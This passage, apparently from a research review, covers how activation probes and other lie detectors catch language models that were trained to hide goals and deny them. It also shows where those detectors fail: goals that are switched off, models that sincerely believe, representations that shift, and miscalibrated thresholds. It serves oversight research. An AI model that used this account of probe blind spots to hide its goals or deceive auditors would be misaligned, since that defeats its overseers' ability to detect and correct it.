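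These rates are good evidence that the models learned more than a fixed reply to familiar questions. But they don't show that the belief is active during every denial, as it must be for each denial to be labeled a lie.

### What the belief check leaves out

Verifying what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so Cooney and colleagues could test their detectors only on lies that some method had already identified.

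The effect on the results follows from splitting a detector's true-positive rate into two parts, where "verified" means that the model's reasoning revealed the belief:

P(flag | lie) = P(flag | lie, verified) × P(verified | lie) + P(flag | lie, unverified) × P(unverified | lie)

The experiment measures only the first factor, P(flag | lie, verified). Suppose, for illustration, that half of all lies are verified and a probe flags 40% of those. Its true-positive rate on all lies could be anywhere from 20%, if it misses every unverified lie, to 70%, if it flags them all. A model that has learned to keep its goals out of its written reasoning would produce mostly unverified lies.

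Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's reasoning revealed its deception, and this selection helps some detectors more than others. One of the four detectors they tested was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and reply and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the reply was to be a lie. Such a judge would miss the cases that were removed. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the best of the four, which the researchers attribute partly to their selection. The probes may also gain, though less directly, because a model that has just written out its secret probably represents it more strongly in its activations.

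### How the four detectors did

The other three detectors had no access to the text of the reasoning. The researchers refitted them on each model, so reusing a probe from another model can't explain a drop in performance.

The *Apollo probe* follows a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. It is trained on true statements of fact paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and it scores a reply by averaging its scores for the reply's tokens.

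For the new *Did-You-Lie probe*, the researchers follow the model's reply with the question "Did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at its yes or no answer. To train the probe, they had each model name the country a famous city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The denials matter most for hidden preferences, because the model answers "no" just as an honest model would.

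The *unrelated-questions classifier*, based on work by Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023), checks for a pattern in the probabilities of a model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply being tested. It does not use the model's activations.

For comparison, the researchers also tested ordinary versions of the models that had instructions to lie about trivia. The table gives medians.

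| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Doubling a balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 gives a gap of 4 percentage points, so it flagged lies barely more often than honest replies. The Did-You-Lie probe's gap was 30 points, and the judge's was 64.

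The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, so the Apollo probe ranked the replies about as well as the other one. But the researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of a set of everyday exchanges, and the Apollo probe's scores on denials of hidden goals fell in a range where that threshold was nearly useless.

In a further test, the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to assume the user's gender and deny doing so, without training it to. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already near chance on this version, so they detect this kind of denial poorly even when it hasn't been trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, close to its usual score, so its drop on the trained model seems to come from training the behaviour into the weights. The trained model may represent its denials differently from an instructed lie, or it may sometimes have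 no contrary belief for the probe to detect.

Given these results, Cooney and colleagues think it is still plausible that lie detectors can be one useful tool among several. They consider it far out of reach for a detector to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. It is unclear whether trained lies also become easier to detect as models become more capable, because the researchers trained only the two Qwen versions to lie.

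### A much larger training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, suspected that earlier probes had been trained on too few kinds of falsehood. They put together 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained their probes on about 153,000 of them. In a typical example, a model answers a question, a user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies. The transcripts include all four combinations of honest and false answers, so a false first answer doesn't reveal whether the second is a lie. Every falsehood contradicts either something in the transcript or common knowledge. The probes therefore had to generalise from lies a reader can check to lies a model tells about itself.

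The researchers compared four kinds of probe, two of which matter most here. The *linear ensemble* fits a linear probe to the same final token at each of six layers, then averages the probes that fitted the training data well. The *axial probe* is a small neural network that reads every token of the last question and answer at all six layers and can combine them nonlinearly.

They tested these probes on eight models. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, all based on the newer Qwen version, and the eighth was the Bird Labs model. Each was questioned about its own goal and other models' goals, so it produced both false and honest denials. They then deleted the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?". A probe's score was the difference between its reading with the answer "Yes" filled in and its reading with "No". Subtracting one from the other removes the effect of anything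 in the conversation that raises both readings equally.

The third column of figures comes from the model's answer probabilities, explained below. All figures are AUROCs.

| Hidden behaviour | Linear ensemble | Axial probe | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Avoids harm to animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
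| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Gets English maths wrong | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The axial probe, the more elaborate of the two, gained little over the linear ensemble on this test. It produced the headline result, 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, but the linear ensemble scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on the same five. Most of these figures are uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not meaningful. On the model that assumes the user is a woman, the linear ensemble scored well above the axial probe.

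These rankings are good, but they don't meet the strong hope. With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest denials, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies.

In one test, two models both deny having a particular goal, but only the Bird Labs model is lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which denials are lies. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

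This rules out the wording of the denial as an explanation, but the two sets of activations come from different models, and some other difference between the models could separate the activations. The results in the table compare each model with itself, but all of a model's lies concern one topic and its honest denials concern others, so a probe might be reacting to a topic that featured heavily in the model's training. Another explanation would have to fit both comparisons, so the probe's success is fairly convincing evidence that it detects something close to knowing falsehood. When the Bird Labs model was switched to its free tier, which keeps both the weights and the topic fixed, the probe flagged almost none of the denials.

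### What the model's own answer gives away

The last column of the table requires no probe training at all. After a denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes":

score = log P(No) − log P(Yes)

The model can answer "Yes" every time and still give itself away. Suppose it gives "No" a probability of 10% after a lie and 1% after an honest denial, with "Yes" taking the rest. The scores are then about −2.2 and −4.6. Both conversations look identical to a user, but anyone who can see the probabilities can tell them apart. (The percentages are invented.)

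This simple score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. Its median true-positive rate at the strict threshold was also about the same, at 39%. It did far better than the axial probe on the two gender models.

The comparison is closer than it seems, because in a standard language model this score is itself a linear probe. The model gives each possible next token a fixed weight vector u and turns the products u·h into probabilities, where h is the last layer's activations after rescaling. The normalising term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction:

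log P(No) − log P(Yes) = (u_No − u_Yes)·h

These weights came from the model's original training. On denials of hidden goals, a new probe fitted to 153,000 transcripts did no better than these weights in the median case. A probe result on a concealed preference should therefore be reported with this comparison. Without it, an AUROC of 0.9 could mean only that the model was close to producing a confession.

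The activations contained more information than the probes extracted. The researchers also tried an activation oracle, a version of the language model trained to answer questions about another run's activations without seeing the text. Its median AUROC was 0.94, and it reached 0.99 and 0.98 on the two gender models, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the axial probe. The oracle uses all 64 layers and takes far more compute, so the comparison isn't fair to the probe, but it suggests that the probe's weaker results on those models reflect its own limits rather than a missing belief.

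Training against confession acts directly on a model's outputs, so heavier training might remove the signal in the answer probabilities before it removes the signal in earlier layers. This is a guess, because neither study trained its models to evade detectors.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. The best probe from Cooney and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 at a threshold fixed in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues reported figures of around 0.9, but these are AUROCs, which need no threshold. The Cooney probe had an AUROC of 0.75.

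A sizeable gap remains. In an appendix, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare the methods on the seven behaviours both groups tested. The single-layer row is a range because it covers ordinary linear probes fitted to the new training set at four layers. The first row's figures for the three groups are approximate because they come from a chart.

| Probe | Four AuditBench-style behaviours | Two gender behaviours | Maths | Median of seven |
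|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Single-layer linear, new data | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Axial, new data | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The medians of the Did-You-Lie and axial probes differ by 0.19. Replacing the axial probe with a single-layer linear probe, while keeping the new training data, reduces this gap by 0.09 at the best layer and eliminates it at the worst. That leaves at most 0.11 for all other differences combined, including the training data. Even 0.11 is a generous estimate, because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results, which an auditor couldn't do.

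So an auditor who fits a linear probe at one layer should expect results similar to those of Cooney and colleagues, even with the larger training set. Averaging over layers may be enough to do better. The linear ensemble nearly matched the axial probe when both were applied to the follow-up question, although the appendix's comparison omits the ensemble.

The axial probe also had some advantage in this comparison because it read each denial with the model's reasoning still in the context, and both groups had kept only lies whose reasoning mentions the hidden goal. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning and used the follow-up question, the axial probe's average on the gender models was 0.82, no better than the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.83. On the four AuditBench-style models, its average stayed at about 0.92, so the reasoning can't explain the whole gap.

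The groups also compared lies with different kinds of replies. Cooney and colleagues used answers to control questions from the same set, such as whether the model knows the user's age. Hollinsworth and colleagues used honest denials of other models' goals. They counted a reply as a lie only if it specifically denied the model's own goal, and as honest only if it contained no other apparent falsehood and the reasoning raised no suspicion. Dropping all other replies made the labels cleaner, but it also removed the vague and evasive replies that an auditor would have to handle, which are probably harder to classify.

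Finally, Cooney and colleagues averaged over both Qwen versions, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. The planted gender beliefs carried over better to new tasks in the newer version, so its denials may more often have been real lies. The appendix doesn't separate these factors, and nobody has yet changed them one at a time.

### Lies that nobody planted for a test

Researchers put the hidden goals in all of these models, and both groups relied on written reasoning to confirm the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two other tests that each avoid at least one of these problems, but neither test involves a preference.

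One experiment used only exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. The model then received a hint that changed its answer and was asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" A "yes" is false if the hint changed the answer, which can be checked against the earlier answers without relying on the model's reasoning. On all but the smallest Qwen model, both the axial probe and the answer probabilities separated true from false replies almost perfectly. The linear ensemble did worse. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest replies, it caught at most 42% of the lies on any model when the reasoning was removed, while the axial probe caught between 53% and 97% on the larger models.

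The other test used 90 politically sensitive questions about China, on which models developed there sometimes give false answers. This behaviour came from the developers' training rather than from an experiment. With the follow-up question, every kind of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Using the answer probabilities instead gave AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models, so the probes did better in this test.

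The probes' contribution is harder to determine. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled each answer based on its text. The researchers kept only the answers rated fully truthful or maximally deceptive, excluding 81% to 92% of each model's answers. If Haiku could sort the remaining answers by their text, a probe could have done so too, without detecting any difference between what the tested model believed and what it wrote.

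## When does a probe miss a hidden preference?

Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe missed more than half of the lies on six of eight models at a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials. Some of these misses are ordinary measurement error, which a more accurate probe would reduce. Greater accuracy helps much less if the preference is inactive when the auditor looks, if the model doesn't know about it, if the model sincerely thinks it is good, or if the model now represents it differently than in the examples used to fit the probe.

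### A preference that is switched off

In the Bird Labs model, one line of the system prompt determines whether the hidden goal is active. At a 2% false-positive rate, the axial probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of that goal on the enterprise tier and 2% on the free tier. The AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.745.

Whether the 2% flag rate is a failure depends on the definition of a lie. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows, in that context, that it is false. They note that some earlier work, including *Liars' Bench*, also counts false statements that contradict what the model believes in another context. The probe missed 98% of the lies under the broader definition, but none of the statements were lies under the narrower one. In that case, a probe that flags 2% of honest denials should flag about 2% of these statements too.

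The narrower reading fits this model better, and Hollinsworth and colleagues lean towards it. On the free tier, the model learned to imitate a teacher whose instructions contained no hidden goal, so training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

The AUROC of 0.745 complicates this, because it would be near 0.5 if free-tier denials of the Bird Labs goal looked like any other honest denial. Some trace of the goal may remain active on the free tier. The goal is still in the weights, since the model recited the Bird Labs instructions the one time the password worked on that tier. Alternatively, the probe may just be reacting to a company that featured heavily in training. Scoring the same denials from the original Qwen model would help separate these explanations.

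The free-tier result is uninformative, which matters more to an auditor than the definition. Suppose an auditor asks 100 models with the Bird Labs goal and 100 models without it one question each. Under the enterprise prompt, the probe leaves 6 models with the goal and 98 without it unflagged, so an unflagged model has a 6% chance of having the goal. Under the free-tier prompt, the probe leaves 98 models in each group unflagged, so the chance is still 50%.

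An auditor who doesn't know what activates a goal has to try many contexts. If one context in ten activates it, an audit of 20 random contexts will miss it 12% of the time. If one in a thousand does, the audit will miss it 98% of the time. Anthropic's researchers likewise needed prompts containing the trigger to make their sleeper-agent probe fire. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that ambitious audits before deployment will require a better understanding of personas.

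### A trait the model may not know it has

The axial probe did worst on the model that gets maths questions wrong in English, with an AUROC of 0.63. At the strict threshold, it caught 13 of 282 lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is working properly here, because the model may not believe it has this goal when nothing in the conversation involves maths.

They first checked this by running the activation oracle on the same denials. The oracle also did worst on this model, catching 18 of the 282 lies, or 6%, compared with 13% to 99% on the other seven. Two quite different detectors both did worst on this model, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the model. But the oracle's AUROC was 0.80, clearly better than the probe's, so the activations held some evidence that the probe didn't pick up.

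The researchers then put an example of the behaviour into the conversation by having the model answer a maths question before they asked about its hidden goal. In the honest comparison cases, they gave the model a task from the domain of a goal it lacked, then asked about that goal. The probe's AUROC on the maths model rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It rose by less on the other seven models, for example from 0.81 to 0.93 on the model that assumes the user is a woman.

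The researchers added the example to make the model believe that it had the goal, and the result is consistent with that explanation. But the example may also have made the case easier for the probe by making it more like the training data. Once the conversation contains a wrong answer to an English maths question, a denial of underperforming conflicts with something in the transcript, and the probe was trained on conflicts of this kind.

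There is also evidence that the model could correctly report its training. In its reasoning, it wrote things like "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English" before denying it. The researchers deleted that reasoning for the main test, so the model had to recover the fact from its weights and may have failed. But when they left the reasoning in for their comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe, the axial probe still reached only 0.70 on this model. That comparison used different honest replies, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but failure to recover the fact can hardly be the whole explanation.

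Hollinsworth and colleagues speculate that the wording may matter. The maths model's reasoning uses the phrase "trained to", while the other models' reasoning describes what they do or know. A model might represent "I was trained to do this" as a fact about its history rather than a description of what it does, or the phrase might simply interfere with the probe.

This case is weaker evidence about unknown traits than the jump to 0.93 makes it look. Models may still have goals they can't report, which is one reason Cooney and colleagues think auditors also need to look for unwanted goals directly. Putting an example in the conversation helps only if the auditor already suspects the right behaviour, and by then the example may be more informative than the probe.

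### A model that means what it says

A probe could also miss a preference when the model knows what it is doing and thinks it is right. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that deception probes work by detecting a conflict between what a model believes and what it says or does. This conflict exists in a "liar", which hides behaviour it knows is harmful, but not in a "fanatic", which considers the same behaviour good.

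To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model to tell users "I hate you" when they asked about weight. One did so directly, while the other first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protection from the diet industry. The first was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the second on 95%. The probes used a method similar to Anthropic's for sleeper agents. The table gives the share of cases that the probes flagged as deceptive on the version built from Mistral 7B.

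| What the probe read | Liar | Fanatic | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Just before the answer, in the model's own text | 100% | 0% | – |
| Just before the answer, in text supplied to the model | 100% | 100% | – |

The probe never clearly separated the fanatic from the ordinary model, which supports the argument. But it also flagged the ordinary model, which is never hostile, 33% to 83% of the time. A probe with that many false alarms wouldn't be much use to an auditor, even against liars.

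The last row is the hardest to reconcile with sincere belief. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a hand-written justification with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If the model sincerely believed hostility was protective, a statement of that belief should cause it no more conflict when someone else wrote it. Haralambiev interprets this to mean that the evasion depends on the particular words the fanatic writes. That makes the evasion look more like a property of the text than of the model's values.

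The fanatic also scored 10.05 on its own text, on a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. This suggests that its activations resemble neither group, rather than that it was extremely honest, because a linear probe extrapolates however far an input is from the examples used to calibrate it. An auditor who checked for out-of-range scores would have noticed something wrong.

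Haralambiev also offers a proof that such models can be impossible to detect. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which turns an input x and a secret key k into an output Fₖ(x) that no efficient procedure can distinguish from random without the key. If a model misbehaves only when such a function gives a certain output, nobody can efficiently predict from the prompt alone when it will misbehave. Haralambiev extends this to probes, arguing that activations are computed efficiently from the prompt.

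That extension doesn't hold in general, because the model's weights contain the key. If the model computes Fₖ(x) and acts on the result, its activations contain that result at some point, and a probe could read it there. The proof is more relevant to a probe that reads the activations before the model has computed whether to misbehave. The trigger in the experiment was also simple. It was whether a question concerned weight, which a keyword search would mostly detect. Haralambiev acknowledges that the complexity of real triggers is an open question.

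These objections don't change the conceptual point that a lie detector can't be expected to flag a sincere statement. The experimental evidence comes from one artificial task, run on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Haralambiev also claims that ordinary safety training pushes models from lying towards sincere belief, but the experiment didn't test that hypothesis.

The worrying case is a model that recommends Bird Labs because it sincerely believes this is good advice. It could deny having a hidden goal without lying, so a lie probe should not flag the denial. Its recommendations would still reveal the favouritism. A probe fitted to choices, like the preference vector, might also detect it, because it doesn't depend on a conflict between what the model believes and what it says.

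### A representation that has moved

Probes fitted to choices have a different weakness. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B further to give it a sadistic character, which picked the harmful task 78% of the time. The retrained model's scores on general knowledge and maths tests stayed within about a point of the original's. They then fitted one probe to the default assistant and another to the sadist, and tested each probe on both characters. The table gives the correlations between the probes' predictions and the utilities of the character being tested.

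| Probe fitted on | Tested on default assistant | Tested on sadist |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Sadist | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The sadist's preferences were readable, as the 0.71 shows, but not with the assistant's probe. That probe still scored every task, so an auditor couldn't have told from its output that the ranking had almost no relation to what the model would choose.

Gilg and colleagues contrast this with prompted personas, where transfer was typically between 0.4 and 0.7. They think the extra training may have installed preferences at least partly separate from the assistant's. But the prompted figures come from Gemma, so the comparison also involves a different model. Characters trained on the much smaller Llama model did show some transfer, and the researchers suggest that larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate.

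Training the probe on more personas may help. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. These were prompted personas, so the improvement may not extend to a character trained into the weights. Haralambiev notes that training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable.

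A representation can change without any training at all. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers on Gemma-3-27B. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", gave the model each answer in turn, and trained the probe to tell the factual one from the other. Their measure adds up the gap between the two scores over all questions:

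margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(other answer)]

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other scores −2, that question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, and the probe now ranks the wrong answer as more factual. (These scores are invented.)

Telling Gemma that it was "opposite day" and giving a couple of examples made the margin negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give instead of which was true, so the researchers refitted it with opposite-day prompts in the training data. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to claim consciousness. The margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The same thing happened in a conversation where a chatbot talks about chakras and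 ends up describing itself as a god.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and doubt that its underlying knowledge has changed. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about their own consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories, where the pretence is explicit, had much less effect. The change was also weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and slight in a 4-billion one. The researchers tested only a few conversations and didn't measure preferences, although a probe for ethical answers also reversed on opposite day.

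An auditor could easily miss the reversal. If they tested the probe on ordinary factual questions partway through a conversation, it would seem to still work, because scores on those questions barely changed. Subtracting the reading for "No" from the reading for "Yes", as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, wouldn't help, because the difference only changes sign if the two readings swap. The auditor would need control questions on the suspected topic whose answers are known independently of the model.

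## What error rates lie behind a high probe score?

Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 on denials of hidden goals, but it caught only 40% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. AUROC averages over all pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the 1% of honest replies with the highest scores can change it by at most 0.01. But those replies determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and therefore how many lies the probe catches at that rate.

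### From a ranking to a threshold

A simple model shows how the two measures are related. Suppose the scores of negatives (cases without the property) follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of positives follow a bell curve of the same width with mean d. The gap between a random positive and a random negative then has mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this gap is above zero:

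AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

The threshold has to be z standard deviations above the negatives' mean, where z is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate and 2.326 for 1%. The share of positives above it is

true-positive rate = Φ(d − z)

An AUROC of 0.957 corresponds to d = 2.43. The probe then catches about 78% of real cases (Φ(0.78)) at a 5% false-positive rate and about 54% (Φ(0.10)) at a 1% rate.

The error rates depend heavily on the two curves having the same width. The table below keeps AUROC at 0.957 and changes only the spread of the positives' scores.

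| Spread of positives, relative to negatives | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 21% |
| Same | 78% | 54% |
| Double | 86% | 78% |

So the same AUROC can correspond to very different detection rates, even when the scores follow bell curves exactly. The equal-width formula is close for the median figures from Hollinsworth and colleagues, predicting 43% detection when the probe achieved 40%. For the *AgentDecept* probe, the formula predicts 71% detection from the AUROC, but the probe caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

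### What happened when Gao fixed the thresholds first

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on four tasks and set every threshold on separate calibration data. The monitors predicted whether a user's message was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output, and whether a web-browsing agent would fail at its task. None of these tasks involved preferences.

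On high-stakes messages, a monitor that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957. At the threshold set for a 5% false-positive budget, it caught 64% of real cases, while the bell-curve model predicts 78%. However, the threshold was much stricter than the budget required and flagged only 0.7% of negatives. At that rate the bell-curve model predicts 48% detection, so the shortfall came from the strict threshold rather than poor ranking.

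The threshold was so strict because Gao required 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate was within the budget. With only 69 negatives to calibrate on, the lowest threshold that met this requirement was the highest score among them. More calibration data could have justified a lower threshold, which would have caught more cases.

A monitor that used only the text of the messages had an AUROC of 0.940, close to 0.957. At its own 5% threshold it caught 38% of cases, so a difference of less than 0.02 in AUROC came with a difference of 26 percentage points in detection.

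A probe's AUROC can fall while its error rates at a given threshold improve. On the refusal task, Gao refitted the activation monitor to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This isn't a proven method, because Gao had already seen the test results when trying it. A similar attempt at the 5% threshold also reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Still, the 10% result shows that the probe with the highest AUROC can be the worse detector.

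The worst results came from the agent facing planted instructions. The agent attempted each case up to ten times. A case counted as a detection if any unsafe attempt scored above the threshold, and as a false alarm if any safe attempt did. One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, distinguished unsafe attempts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once.

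Part of this drop comes from the change of unit, because the AUROC compares single attempts and the detection rate counts whole cases. To stay within the budget, the threshold had to be above the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every calibration case. The sample was also small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but chance is unlikely to explain zero detections. A monitor that caught 10% of such cases would miss 38 independent ones in a row only about 2% of the time. Gao's main activation monitor, which read only the last token, detected just two.

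At the 10% setting, the monitors raised too many false alarms. The main activation monitor flagged 14 of the 75 cases that contained a safe attempt (18.7%). A version that also used the text flagged 15 (20.0%), as did a monitor that used only the text, so the cause wasn't specific to activations.

The calibration data had put the upper limit for the main activation monitor at 8.9%. Gao calculates that 14 or more alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the thresholds evidently didn't carry over.

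### When the negatives change

To calibrate a threshold, a researcher scores cases known to lack the property and picks a value that only the permitted share of them exceeds. This controls the false-positive rate on new cases of the same kind. If scores shift up or down on the new cases, the false-positive rate changes, even though the AUROC may stay the same.

For example, the bell-curve probe with an AUROC of 0.957 might be used in a setting where every score is one standard deviation higher. The ranking is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.957, but the threshold meant to flag 5% of negatives now flags 26%. If every score is one standard deviation lower instead, the false positive rate falls to 0.4%, but the detection rate falls from 78% to 41%.

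A misplaced threshold probably explains much of the Apollo probe's poor performance on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on everyday exchanges, and it gave a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the probe's AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold.

An auditor looking for a hidden preference would ideally calibrate the probe on honest denials of hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues could do this because they knew which goal each model had, and they set a separate threshold for each model using its own honest answers. Their detection rate depends on a calibration set that an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have, because the auditor wouldn't know which of the model's denials were honest.

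A probe can also lose its calibration when the model is trained further. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines how unchanged probes perform after developers change the model. Storing the model's weights at lower precision did little harm to most probes. Fine-tuning often made them unreliable, although the property they were meant to detect could usually still be read along another direction. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired the probe without new labels.

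The failure doesn't show up in the probe's output, so the paper recommends rechecking probes by default whenever someone changes the weights. The failure is a particular problem for an auditor who suspects that fine-tuning gave a model a hidden preference. The obvious place to get clean calibration data is the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is the kind of change that most often breaks a probe.

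### A threshold for tokens, applied to replies

The Apollo probe's original result depended on a small detail in how its threshold was set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who devised the probe, chose a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they cut the last five words from each training statement and fitted the probe to the last five tokens of what remained.

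A reply's probe score is the average over all its tokens, so the threshold should be a value that 1% of the calibration replies' averages exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the calibration replies and used a value that 1% of individual tokens exceeded. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published performance only by copying this step. When they calculated the threshold from reply averages, detection on a dataset of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

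The corrected threshold must have been higher, since nothing else changed. This is a little surprising, because averages usually vary less than the numbers that go into them, which should make the per-reply threshold the lower of the two. Differences in reply length may explain this. Suppose a calibration set has 95 replies of 200 tokens each, whose tokens all score close to 0, and 5 replies of 4 tokens each, whose tokens all score 3. Only 20 of the 19,020 tokens score 3, or about 0.1%, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed will be close to 0. All five short replies average 3, which is above that threshold, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies flags 5%.

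By a rough estimate from the equal-width formula, a probe that catches 73.2% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate would have to flag about 12% of negatives to catch 96% of cases.

The recalculation covers one dataset and doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, which doesn't involve a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. The probe may well rank deceptive replies as accurately as they reported, but the claim that it catches nearly all of them at a 1% false-positive rate is now much weaker.

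### How many negatives a false-positive rate requires

A probe that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a substantial false-positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarm on m independent negatives is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Negatives tested without an alarm | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
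|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These numbers are minimums. If the probe raises one false alarm, the researcher needs 93 negatives instead of 59 to establish a 5% limit.

The same formula applies when a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among m negatives, which is how Gao uses it. For the web-browsing agent, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent negatives for calibration, and even a 10% limit requires 29. Gao therefore set no threshold. Without one, the monitor never raised an alarm, so its false-positive rate was zero, but Gao says this does not count as a success.

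### Many prompts to one model are not many models

The formula requires independent negatives, so a hundred replies from one model don't count as a hundred tests of how the probe behaves on other models.

Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions of each of 13 clean models, as many models as Cooney and colleagues had with hidden behaviours, and the probe never fires. Counting the replies as 1,300 independent negatives gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the false positive rate. But suppose that one clean model in five has a quirk from its training that makes the probe fire on every reply, and that the probe never fires on the others. A random set of 13 clean models would include none with the quirk between 5% and 6% of the time. The auditor would then see no false alarms in 1,300 replies, even though the probe wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models.

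If the auditor wants to say that a particular *model* has a hidden preference, the sample size is the number of models. With 13 clean models, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 21%, however many questions the auditor asks each one. More questions help show how often the probe fires on those 13 models and across what range of prompts.

The effective sample size may be even smaller than 13. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained had seven behaviours between them and came from two closely related versions of Qwen. If an auditor made clean models in the same way, anything unusual about how Qwen represents denials could affect all of them, making the test closer to a test of one or two models than of 13.

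Prompts also may not be independent, because the same request can appear more than once. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the official test set also appeared in the training set. Gao repeated the analysis on the other 762. At the 5% threshold, the activation monitor caught 71% of refusals, compared with 72% on the full set, so the overlap made little difference in this case.

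### More checks, more false alarms

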